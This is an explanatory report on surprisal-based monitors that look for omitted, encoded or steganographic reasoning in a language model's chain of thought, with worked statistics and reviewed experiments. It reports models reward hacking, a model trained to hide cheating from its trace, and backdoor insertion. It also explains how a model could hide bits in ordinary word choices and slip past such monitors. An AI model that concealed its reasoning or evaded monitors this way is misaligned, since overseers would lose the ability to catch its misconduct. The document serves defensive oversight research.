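# Using a Small Model's Surprise to Detect Hidden Reasoning in a Large Model's Chain of Thought

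## Reasoning traces, surprisal and the kinds of hidden reasoning

Surprisal-based detection is a proposed way to check whether a language model's written reasoning omits or conceals something. Many capable language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model that writes the trace is the target model. A second model, the predictor, which is smaller or trained differently, can assign a probability to each piece of text in the trace. Pieces with very low probabilities may mark a skipped step, a private code or a hidden message.

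### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the opening "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To score existing text, the program instead looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually comes next. In surprisal-based detection, the predictor scores the target's trace this way. The scoring resembles a game that Claude Shannon devised in the early days of information theory, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after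 each miss.

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The term does not imply that the model feels surprise.

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the predictor gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 6.64 bits, and the mean is 3.21 bits. Perplexity is two raised to the mean surprisal, here about 9.3. On average, the predictor was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about nine equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin calculate the same quantity by multiplying the probabilities (0.00125), taking the inverse (800) and then taking the nth root for a text of n tokens, here the cube root. Without this adjustment for length, long texts would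 tend to seem more surprising than short ones, because each extra token makes the whole text less probable.

Surprisal and perplexity depend on the model as well as the text. A line of algebra may have lower surprisal for a model trained on a lot of mathematics than for one trained on little. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split it the same way.

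### Why overseers read reasoning traces

Developers first obtained reasoning traces by putting worked examples in the prompt. They now use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train models to produce traces on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the trace can take any form that helps the model reach it.

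This arrangement has a useful side effect for safety. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in their position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a trace free of direct rewards may contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intent to misbehave. Models that exploited a flaw in a test or obeyed a malicious web page have often written in their traces that they were doing so, with phrases like "Let's hack". A monitor, usually another language model, can read the trace and flag these passages before the monitored model acts.

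There are two reasons to expect relevant reasoning in the trace. The first is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, but this is a weak guarantee because further training can change the habit. The second is that a long enough chain of dependent steps must run through the trace. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads that token. Korbak and colleagues concede that this constraint ensures only that some of the reasoning is in the trace. Other reasoning may be missing, and people may be unable to understand what they find.

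*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the traces of five reasoning models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Each trace was graded for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the steps that lead to the answer). Average scores were above 97 per cent for legibility and above 95 per cent for coverage. These results are reassuring about ordinary traces, but the grading did not test for deliberate concealment. A trace with a well-hidden second meaning could in principle score highly on both measures.

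### Five things a detector might find

High surprisal could have several causes, some of which should worry an overseer more than others. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted reasoning | Reasons inside the network and leaves the steps out of the trace | Asked the price of 17 boxes at $24 each, the model writes only "Multiply the two. The total is $408." |
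| Encoded reasoning | Writes the steps in a form that readers cannot follow, with no attempt to look innocent | "heron plum 17, fen fen slate, plum: 408", where the odd words stand for partial sums |
| Steganographic messaging | Hides a given piece of information in ordinary-looking text, without computing in that text | Given the door code 312, the model writes a gardening note with paragraphs of three, one and two sentences |
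| Steganographic reasoning | Computes by means of text that appears to be about something else | In a comparison of hotels, the number of adjectives for each hotel records a running total, which the model reads back before adding the next number |
| Language drift | Moves away from ordinary human language during training, whether or not anything is hidden | "17x24 split 20/4, 340+68, 408 ok ship", with every step present in clipped shorthand |

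The term "hidden reasoning" covers omitted, encoded and steganographic reasoning. It excludes steganographic messaging because the model doesn't reason in the hidden channel, though an overseer would still want to know about the message. Language drift can become encoded reasoning if it goes far enough, but a reader can work out the shorthand in the table in a moment.

Omitted reasoning corresponds roughly to low coverage, and encoded reasoning to low legibility. Emmons and colleagues grade the two separately, so an unreadable trace can get full marks for coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step. A trace can also look complete when it omits the real reasoning. In post-hoc rationalization, a model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible argument for it, leaving out the reasoning that produced the answer.

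Steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning are harder to tell apart from the outside, because both leave a coded value in ordinary-looking text. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish them partly by corrupting one of the hidden values and checking whether the error carries through the rest of the calculation. If it does, the model was using the hidden text as a scratchpad; otherwise, it probably worked out the values internally and only recorded them. They report that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

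The definitions in the table largely follow theirs, but the literature has no settled vocabulary. The term "encoded reasoning" causes the most confusion. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) uses it for any trace that a monitor cannot follow, including cases of linguistic drift, steganography and "alien reasoning", which relies on concepts that no human has. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses it for reasoning that hides information within text that seems interpretable, which is close to steganographic reasoning in the table. The same paper uses "internalized reasoning" for a form of omitted reasoning.

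The meaning of "steganographic" also varies. The 2025 paper *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* uses "steganographic reasoning" for a model passing coded information to its own later steps, and "steganographic communication" for one model passing it to another. Schulz and colleagues class the behaviour in that paper as encoded reasoning because the model made no attempt to look innocuous. The post *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* set out a taxonomy because its authors had noticed safety researchers misunderstanding one another. Some, for instance, used "neuralese" for reasoning that stays in the network's internal activations, and others for a strange language written in tokens. The rest of this report uses the five terms as defined in the table, and notes where a paper's usage differs in a way that affects its results.

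### Two links from hidden reasoning to a high score

Surprisal can reveal hidden reasoning only if the reasoning changes the tokens that the target writes and the predictor gives those changed tokens a low probability.

Post-hoc rationalization may not change the text. If the model would have written the same argument with or without a prior decision, no method that reads only the text can tell the two cases apart. Omitting a step does sometimes make the text harder to predict. In the example of the boxes, a predictor that cannot multiply 17 by 24 in one step will give "408" a low probability if the target writes it without any working. Had the target first written "340 + 68", the same token would have been easy to predict. But a predictor that can do the multiplication unaided will give "408" a high probability in either case, so the omission will not show in the scores.

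Steganography is most likely to escape detection at the second link. Suppose a model hides one binary digit by choosing between "big" and "large" at a point where the predictor gives each word a probability of 0.4. Either choice has a surprisal of 1.32 bits, which is unremarkable, so the text can carry the message without containing any improbable token. By contrast, almost any predictor trained on ordinary English would give a high surprisal to encoded reasoning of the "heron plum" sort.

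Neither link works in reverse. A trace can have high surprisal because the subject is difficult or the target's style has drifted, even if nothing is hidden. A score therefore means little without a reference distribution, the set of scores or texts that defines what counts as normal. Choosing one is difficult. Classical methods for detecting steganography require a known distribution of innocent signals, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody can know this distribution for the reasoning of language models. This is a strong objection to any claim that a surprisal score proves concealment, but a weaker objection to using the score to choose which traces to examine more closely, since an approximate reference may be good enough for that purpose.

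### Measuring a detector

A detector raises an alarm when a trace's score exceeds a threshold. The alarm is a true positive if the trace contains hidden reasoning and a false positive if the trace is honest. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of traces with hidden reasoning that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of honest traces that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either.

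A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it as the chance that a randomly chosen hidden trace scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if two hidden traces have mean surprisals of 4.1 and 2.9 bits and three honest ones have 3.3, 2.5 and 2.2, the hidden trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. With a threshold of 3.5 bits, the detector catches one hidden trace and flags no honest ones. At 2.7 bits, it catches both hidden traces but also flags one of the three honest traces. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 means the hidden traces tend to be less surprising than the honest ones.

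A detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold someone has to use, so its recall and false positive rate matter too. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, for example, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads traces for their meaning and does not use surprisal. They trained a small model to pass the programming tests it could see while keeping its cheating out of the trace. The monitor then caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating solutions and wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent of the others, so it was slightly more likely to flag an honest solution than a dishonest one. Further training to make the traces more informative raised recall to 37.4 per cent, with false positives at 3.9 per cent. When that training did not limit how far the model's answers could shift, recall reached 54.5 per cent, but false positives rose to 20.1 per cent.

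Which result is better depends on how rare cheating is. If 100 of 10,000 traces involved cheating, the monitor would catch about 37 of them at the first pair of rates and raise about 390 false alarms. At the second pair, it would catch about 55 but raise nearly 2,000 false alarms for an overseer to clear.

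## How a surprise score is computed and turned into an alarm

A surprisal monitor computes one or more scores from a reasoning trace and raises an alarm when a score falls outside the range for honest traces. Computing the scores takes a few lines of code. Setting the honest range is harder because surprisal also depends on the subject, the prompt and the habits of the model that wrote the text.

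### From a trace to a number

The monitor gives the predictor the original problem, followed by the target's trace. A single pass through the predictor scores every token. Only the trace's tokens count towards the score, but the predictor needs the problem as context.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, show what can go wrong when the predictor doesn't see the prompt. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A model that scores the reply without the request gives a low probability to "capybara" and "astrophysicist" appearing together, so the reply seems more surprising than typical human or machine writing. Reasoning traces have the same problem whenever the target has seen something the predictor has not. If the target read a file before it started reasoning, a predictor without the file will assign a high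 surprisal to each unusual name the target copies from it.

The two models may also split text into tokens differently. One may treat "408" as a single token and the other as three. The monitor therefore converts the trace back to plain text, removes any special markers that aren't in the predictor's vocabulary, and splits the text again with the predictor's tokenizer. If "408" has a total surprisal of 6 bits, the average is 6 bits per token when it is one token and 2 bits when it is three. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes removes this difference, but scores from different predictors still aren't interchangeable because the models differ in what they can predict.

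The monitor then has to combine hundreds or thousands of surprisals. A mean over the whole trace works well for detecting a slight change throughout, such as a shift in vocabulary, but it can miss a short surprising passage. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens averages 1 bit per token, except for 20 tokens of private code that average 6 bits. The overall mean is 1.1 bits, which may not stand out, but a sliding window of 25 tokens that covers the code has a mean of 5 bits.

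Windowed perplexity also varies during ordinary reasoning. *OPERA* (2026), a paper on training models for open-ended reasoning, used a 25-token window to follow perplexity through long traces. The median stayed low and stable for most of their length, but perplexity was higher at many points where words such as "but" and "wait" appeared, especially in the first 2,500 tokens. After about 12,500 tokens, the local values varied more. A monitor that applied the same threshold to every window would probably raise more false alarms towards the end of the trace.

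The maximum surprise score is the most sensitive to a single strange token, but it is also the most likely to raise a false alarm by chance. If one token in 1,000 of honest text has a surprise above 12 bits, and such tokens occur independently, the chance of finding at least one is 39 per cent in a 500-token trace and over 99 per cent in a 5,000-token trace. The threshold for the maximum therefore has to rise with the length of the trace.

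### What the mean measures

Suppose that at some point in a trace the target draws its next token from a distribution P, while the predictor's distribution is Q. Token x appears with probability P(x) and then has a surprisal of −log Q(x). The expected surprisal is therefore the sum, over all tokens, of P(x) × −log Q(x). Since −log Q(x) is the same as −log P(x) + log [P(x)/Q(x)], the sum splits into two parts:

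expected surprisal = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the target's entropy, the sum of P(x) × −log P(x). It is the average surprisal that would remain even if the predictor's probabilities matched the target's exactly. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from target to predictor, is the sum of P(x) × log [P(x)/Q(x)]. It is the extra average surprisal caused by the predictor's wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The mean surprisal of a long trace estimates the average of H(P) + KL(P‖Q) over all positions.

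Suppose the target samples one of two tokens with probability 0.5 each, while the predictor gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The first token has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and the second 3.32 bits. Each comes up half the time, so the expected surprisal is 1.74 bits. Of this, 1 bit is the target's entropy and 0.74 bits are divergence.

Only the divergence indicates that the target is doing something the predictor did not foresee. High surprisal may just mean that the target had many good options. If the target has four equally likely ways to begin a sentence, and the predictor correctly gives each a probability of 0.25, the expected surprisal is 2 bits. That is higher than in the first example, although the predictor has made no mistake.

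The entropy term can outweigh a model's advantage in predicting its own text. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), five of seven models assigned higher average perplexity to their own reasoning on programming problems than to other models' reasoning.

Unusually low surprisal can be a warning too. If a predictor assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and those probabilities are right, surprisal averages 0.47 bits. If the target instead always writes the first token, surprisal is 0.15 bits every time. The score is then lower than normal even though all of it is divergence, because the target's entropy is zero. A model might produce this pattern if it filled its trace with a stock phrase while working out the answer internally, and an alarm triggered only by high scores would miss it.

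Setting a lower limit as well as an upper one helps, but it still misses unfamiliar data that scores between the two. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that such data can have a normal total score with an abnormal mixture of entropy and divergence. The target in the first example has a mean score of 1.74 bits. A target with 1.74 bits of entropy and a perfect predictor would have the same mean, so no threshold on the mean could distinguish the two.

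### When unfamiliar data look too familiar

Researchers ran into this problem while trying to detect out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source than a model's training set. The obvious method was to train a generative model on familiar data and flag anything it gave a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this with Glow, an image model that can compute exact likelihoods. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of things such as dogs and trucks, then tested it on photographs of house numbers.

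The model gave the house numbers an average surprisal of 2.39 bits per dimension (one colour value of one pixel), against 3.46 for new photographs from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave lower surprisal to handwritten digits than to new clothing pictures, at 1.83 bits against 2.96. Two other types of model showed the same pattern, including PixelCNN, which generates an image one value at a time, much as a language model generates text. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give lower surprisal to CIFAR-10 photographs.

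Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the asymmetry by entropy. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary more than photographs of digits, so they have higher surprisal even under a good model. If the gap in entropy is larger than the gap in divergence, the unfamiliar digits score lower. Flaws in the models may also contribute. A perfect model would assign zero probability, and therefore infinite surprisal, to any image that its training source could never produce, but real models do not. Whatever the cause, a simple trace with something hidden in it could score lower than a trace with nothing hidden that works through a hard problem.

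The usual remedy is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities two models give the same data. The logarithm of this ratio is a difference between two surprisals. If the data come from a distribution P and the models' distributions are Q and R, the expected difference is KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖R), because the entropy of P appears in both expected surprisals and cancels.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained their second, "background" model on copies of the familiar data in which they had replaced some of the values at random, usually 10 to 20 per cent. The noise destroyed detailed structure but left general features, such as the amount of black in an image. In the test with clothing and digits, that amount correlated with the likelihood at 0.85. Raw likelihood had an AUC of 0.09 for picking out the digits, far worse than guessing,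 while the likelihood ratio reached 0.99. The gain was smaller on short DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, where the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76.

The same failure occurs with language models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on newsgroup posts and tried to detect film-review sentences. Raw likelihood had an AUC of 0.008, meaning that it almost always ranked the reviews as less surprising than the posts. The reviews were much shorter, and the score did not adjust for length. Comparing the fine-tuned model's likelihood with the original model's raised the AUC to 1.000. Averaging over tokens would also have corrected for length, but the comparison can cancel other features that both models predict equally well.

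An overseer could do something similar with traces by fine-tuning a copy of the predictor on trusted traces and subtracting the original predictor's surprisal from the copy's. Suppose the target's distribution is (0.5, 0.5), the copy's is (0.9, 0.1) and the original's is (0.6, 0.4). The expected surprisal is 1.74 bits for the copy and 1.03 bits for the original. Both include the target's entropy, so it cancels out of the difference, which is 0.71 bits. A positive difference means the trace is less like the trusted traces than like text in general.

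This score could miss some of the strangest traces. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on text-message spam, the ratio did worse than raw likelihood when they had no spam to train on, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.96. They suggest that deliberate misspellings caused this, since the ratio relies on unfamiliar text still being ordinary language. Encoded reasoning made of odd words could cause the same problem, because both versions of the predictor would give it a low probability and the subtraction might remove the signal that the overseer wanted.

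The second model has to capture the right background statistics. *Resultant* (2024) shows that a background model improves average separation only if it gives unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than familiar data, which isn't guaranteed. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) raises the practical objection that someone must identify the background statistics before training a model of them. The relevant statistic may be the number of black pixels for images of clothing, while for reasoning traces it could be the topic, the layout, the amount of algebra or all of these.

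### Subtracting what the predictor expected

Another correction takes less compute because it needs only one model. At each position, the expected surprisal under the predictor's distribution is its entropy, H(Q). Subtracting H(Q) from the observed surprisal shows whether the token was more surprising than the predictor's uncertainty would suggest.

A token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, however the predictor distributed the remaining probability. If the predictor was confident in a different token and gave it a probability of 0.9, the expected surprisal was 0.47 bits, so the difference is 2.85 bits. If the predictor considered ten tokens equally likely and gave each a probability of 0.1, the expected surprisal was also 3.32 bits, so the difference is zero.

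Ai (2026), in *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, goes a step further and divides the difference by the standard deviation of surprisal under the predictor's distribution:

z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

In the example, the standard deviation at the first position is 0.95 bits, so z is 3.0. At the second position, all ten tokens have the same surprisal, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. A practical monitor would need a minimum value for the denominator.

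Ai applied the formula to 1,000 traces for each of four sets of reasoning questions. A large model, Qwen3-Max, wrote the traces, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B was the predictor. Ai marked every token whose z exceeded a fixed threshold and used a smooth moving window to measure how densely the marks occurred. The curves were irregular for single traces, but averages over many traces were similar for two separate halves of the questions. Ai wanted to study how reasoning unfolds, and interprets the marked tokens as important clues that the smaller model would have struggled to find. The correction can therefore remove uncertainty that the predictor recognizes, but a useful insight may still have a high score.

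The predictor's mistakes also affect the corrected score. Its mean is H(P) + KL(P‖Q) − H(Q), where P is the target's next-token distribution and Q is the predictor's, and the two entropies cancel only if they are equal. If the predictor assigns every token the same probability, each token's surprisal equals the expected value, so the score is zero whatever the target writes. If the predictor is too confident, ordinary variation in the target's wording raises the score.

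The best evidence that the correction is worth making comes from detectors of machine-written text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared human passages with passages by five language models, using each model to score its own writing. The average AUC was 0.87 for likelihood alone, 0.50 for entropy alone, and 0.99 for a normalized score that combined the two. Low surprisal was the sign of machine writing here. Machine-written passages typically scored about three standard deviations more predictable than expected, while human passages were close to the expected value. *FIBER* (2026) still uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main signal for a text as a whole.

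The correction also helps when the scorer did not write the text, as is normal for a trace monitor. *When Less is More* (Han, Xu and Cai, 2026) used GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, to score text by five other older models. Subtracting expected surprisal raised the average AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. Also discarding the half of the tokens at the most predictable positions raised it to 0.93. But the same filter lowered the AUC for text by stronger models, from 0.82 to 0.79 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.88 to 0.84 for GPT-4o. An overseer who tuned a score on an older target's traces could easily make it less accurate on a newer target's.

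A token's rank among the predictor's candidates offers another check. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines this rank as one plus the number of tokens to which the predictor gave a higher probability. In the paper's simulations, text from a minor but familiar pattern had an average surprisal of 2.73 and an average rank of 4.3, while text from an unfamiliar pattern averaged 4.73 and 11.6. High surprisal with a rank near the top may therefore point to a less common way of writing, while high surprisal with a rank far down the list suggests a pattern unfamiliar to the predictor.

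### Cross-perplexity

Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, uses a second model to estimate how surprising a text should be. At each position, it takes one model's next-token probabilities and calculates the mean surprisal that the other model would assign to tokens drawn from them. It averages these values over the text to get the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, then divides the text's actual mean surprisal by that logarithm. The two models must share a tokenizer because the calculation matches their probabilities token by token.

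Suppose the predictor's distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and the second model's is (0.8, 0.2). Tokens drawn from the second model would have an average surprisal of 0.79 bits under the predictor. If the target instead draws from (0.5, 0.5), its tokens average 1.74 bits, and the ratio is 1.74 / 0.79, or 2.2. At a position where both models assign probability 0.1 to each of the same ten tokens, any of the ten has a ratio of 1. The division therefore accounts for uncertainty that the two models share.

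In the capybara example, the odd subject raises both the perplexity and the cross-perplexity. The text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the averages for human and machine writing. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so the detector correctly classed it as machine-written. Across news, fiction and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01 per cent of human ones.

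Three of eleven famous human texts, including the US Constitution, were misclassified as machine-written because models have largely memorized them. A trace that recites a well-known proof might also score unusually low. Strings of random tokens averaged about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human writing, so a ratio of this kind would probably still rise if a trace used a crude private code.

The detection rates of machine-text detectors do not carry over to hidden reasoning. These detectors distinguish human text from model text, whereas a trace monitor has to distinguish between two groups of traces that may come from the same model.

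### Building a reference set

Even a corrected score needs a reference distribution. An overseer can collect one in at least three ways, which differ in what they hold constant.

The overseer can run a trusted model on the same tasks as the target and use the predictor's scores on the trusted model's traces as a reference. This controls for subject matter but not for differences in how the models write. Yang and colleagues had several models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and scored the traces with Qwen-2.5-7B. Mean surprisal ranged from 0.55 for Magistral-Small to 1.36 for GPT-OSS-20B, though nobody had trained the models to hide anything. With Magistral-Small as the reference, GPT-OSS-20B could look highly suspicious merely because it writes differently.

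Using the target's own traces avoids that problem. The overseer can choose tasks whose answers a program can check, have people or trusted monitors read the traces, and keep the traces that seem complete. But these tasks may be easier or more uniform than the ones that matter in deployment. A correct answer also does not prove that the trace contains all the reasoning behind it.

A third source of reference traces is an earlier version of the target, from before the training that might have taught it to conceal its reasoning. Comparing the two versions on identical prompts controls for subject and much of the style. This is a natural way to look for language drift, but it does not show whether a change is harmless. With any of the three sources, the overseer can only presume that the reference traces are free of hidden reasoning.

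Whatever their source, the reference traces should resemble the monitored ones in topic, difficulty, length, prompt format and sampling settings. Separate reference distributions for algebra and web research, for example, will usually be narrower than one that combines them. The overseer can then set the threshold a certain number of standard deviations from the mean. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would give about 0.13 per cent false alarms if the scores were normally distributed, but possibly many more if they had a long upper tail. Using a percentile of the reference scores avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it requires plenty of data, since only ten of 1,000 reference traces lie above the 99th percentile. It is also prudent to set the threshold on one part of the reference set and count the false alarms on another.

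### How much text a small shift requires

Averaging over more tokens reduces random variation in the mean surprisal. If the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the mean of n independent tokens has a standard deviation of 2/√n. Suppose hidden reasoning raises the mean by 0.1 bit. That shift equals three standard deviations when 3 × 2/√n = 0.1, which requires n = 3,600 tokens.

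Even then, the monitor would catch only about half of such traces, because the threshold, 0.1 bit above the honest mean, is also the shifted traces' average score. Catching 80 per cent would take about 5,900 tokens. If the shift were 0.05 bits instead, either detection rate would require four times as many tokens.

A concentrated signal is much easier to find. If a passage raises surprisal by 2 bits per token, nine tokens are enough for a three-sigma shift, provided a window fits the passage. But checking more windows raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks 100 independent windows in each trace, and each window has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 9.5 per cent of honest traces will trigger at least one false alarm.

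These figures assume that tokens are independent, which they are not in real text. A hard step may raise surprisal for a whole sentence, and repetition may lower it for a paragraph. If five neighbouring tokens carry only as much information as one independent token, the requirement rises from 3,600 tokens to 18,000.

Variation between topics is a greater obstacle because it does not average out with length. Suppose the true mean for honest traces varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The mean of a 3,600-token trace then has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.033²), or about 0.20 bits. A shift of 0.1 bits is only half a standard deviation, and it would still be about half for a million-token trace. With a longer trace, we can estimate that trace's mean more precisely, but we still don't know the mean for honest traces on the same topic.

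An overseer can reduce this variation by matching topics more closely or by averaging over many traces. With the same figures, averaging 37 traces on different topics would make a shift of 0.1 bit detectable at three sigma. That would help show that a new version of a model writes differently across all its traces, but it would not identify one bad trace among 36 honest ones.

### How many alarms are real

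The rarity of hidden reasoning also limits how reliable an alarm can be. Suppose hidden reasoning occurs in one trace in 10,000, and a monitor detects 80 per cent of cases but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest traces. A million traces would contain 100 real cases, and the monitor would catch 80 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest traces. Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms, or 0.8 per cent, would be real.

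Such an alarm still raises the probability of hidden reasoning from one in 10,000 to about one in 126. A stricter threshold would increase the share of alarms that are real, as the table shows for the same million traces. The table's figures rest on the generous assumption that detection stays at 80 per cent as the threshold rises.

| False positive rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
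|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

Hans and colleagues found that AUC was often uncorrelated with the detection rate at false positive rates below 1 per cent, so they report detection at a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the rate in the bottom row. An overseer would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 independent honest traces to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.01 per cent.

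A second check is often more practical than an extreme threshold. The monitor can pass flagged traces to a stronger trusted model or a person, with the original problem attached and the most surprising passages marked. The reviewer can look for an innocent explanation, such as a name copied from a document or an unusual but valid method. Suppose the reviewer recognizes 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly upholds 1 per cent of the false alarms. Of the 10,079 flagged traces, 72 real cases and about 100 honest traces would remain, so about 42 per cent of the upheld alarms would be real. This calculation assumes the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If both mistake unfamiliar mathematics for hidden reasoning, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.

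## What the detection experiments found

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, proposed that developers use a smaller model's predictions to train a target model to write out its reasoning in continuous steps, without gaps. He called this "Punish Leaps of Logic / Incentivize Local Validity". In *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model*, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues adapted the proposal to detect hidden reasoning, by which they mean only reasoning omitted from the trace. They expected that if the target left out a step, the predictor would predict the next part less accurately.

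### Honest traces, backdoors and cuts

The target model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on interview-level programming problems from the APPS dataset. In the honest condition, it only had to solve the problem. In the other condition, it was also instructed to add a backdoor that made the program return a wrong answer for a secret input of the model's choice. The predictor was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which was not given the backdoor instruction.

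The researchers collected 473 traces in each condition. They discarded 158 of the backdoor traces because Claude had not carried out the secret task, which left 315.

Claude discussed the backdoor openly in these traces, so an ordinary monitor could have caught it by reading them. To imitate omitted reasoning, the researchers deleted text in two ways. They randomly removed lines from both sets, giving each line a 20, 40 or 60 per cent chance of removal. They also had Claude censor the backdoor traces by cutting segments that contained "back door", "side task" or "secret task". Claude made these cuts at the ends of sentences and left the remaining text unchanged. Censoring removed 26 per cent of a trace on average, and between 12 and 48 per cent in the middle half of the traces.

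### Predicting tokens and predicting sentences

The first detector was QwQ-32B's perplexity on each trace, with a high value as the warning sign.

The second detector compared ideas instead of exact words. The researchers split each trace into sentences, gave QwQ-32B the problem and the sentences up to a certain point, and had it write the next one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared the guess with the finished trace and marked it correct if it captured the reasoning and intent of the real next sentence. A trace's score was the share of correct guesses, so a low score was treated as a sign of possible hidden reasoning.

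Suppose the target wrote "Let me sort the array first" and the predictor guessed "We should begin by putting the numbers in order". The different wording would raise perplexity, but the judge would probably accept the guess. Sentence prediction therefore ignores much of the entropy that comes from the many ways to word one thought. However, it takes much more computation. A trace of 200 sentences needs 200 guesses and 200 judgments, while perplexity needs one pass through the predictor.

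As a baseline, the researchers also gave whole traces to Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, and asked it a yes-or-no question about whether the reasoning had skipped any steps.

### What each method detected

Average perplexity rose with the number of deleted lines, and it was about 20 per cent higher for backdoor traces than for honest ones, a difference of roughly 0.26 bits per token (log₂ 1.2). But the distributions overlapped heavily, so the perplexity of a single trace was weak evidence of which set it came from.

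The overlap probably comes more from differences between the problems, and between Claude's attempts at them, than from short traces. If the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 bits, as in the earlier example, about 520 independent tokens would be enough to detect a shift of 0.26 bits at three sigma. Longer traces would not average out the differences between problems and attempts, but comparing honest and backdoor traces problem by problem would remove some of this variation.

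The table shows how the methods did in the three comparisons that the researchers made.

| Comparison | Token perplexity | Sentence prediction | Yes/no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest traces against thinned honest traces | Better than the yes/no monitor at some thresholds | Nearly perfect | Flagged 13% of honest traces and 31% of those thinned by 20% |
| Backdoor traces against thinned backdoor traces | Similar to the row above | Perfect at the best threshold | Flagged 52% of backdoor traces before any thinning |
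| Honest traces against censored backdoor traces | Little better than chance | AUC of 0.925 | Flagged 13% of honest traces and about half of the censored ones |

The last comparison matters most, because an overseer needs a surprisal monitor mainly when the trace does not reveal the target's bad intentions. Perplexity almost failed in that case. The yes/no monitor had a false positive rate of 13 per cent and a detection rate of about 50 per cent, which gives an AUC of roughly 0.7 if we join its single point to the corners of the ROC plot. The yes/no answers of an 8-billion-parameter model were therefore more informative than the perplexity of a model four times its size.

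Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether the predictor needs to see the programming problem. To their surprise, seeing it made little difference to perplexity, and they had no good explanation. This may be because a trace usually restates the problem near the beginning. If seeing the problem saved 2 bits on each of the first 50 tokens of a 2,000-token trace, the mean would fall by only 0.05 bits per token. The result may not hold for tasks where the target draws on long documents throughout its reasoning.

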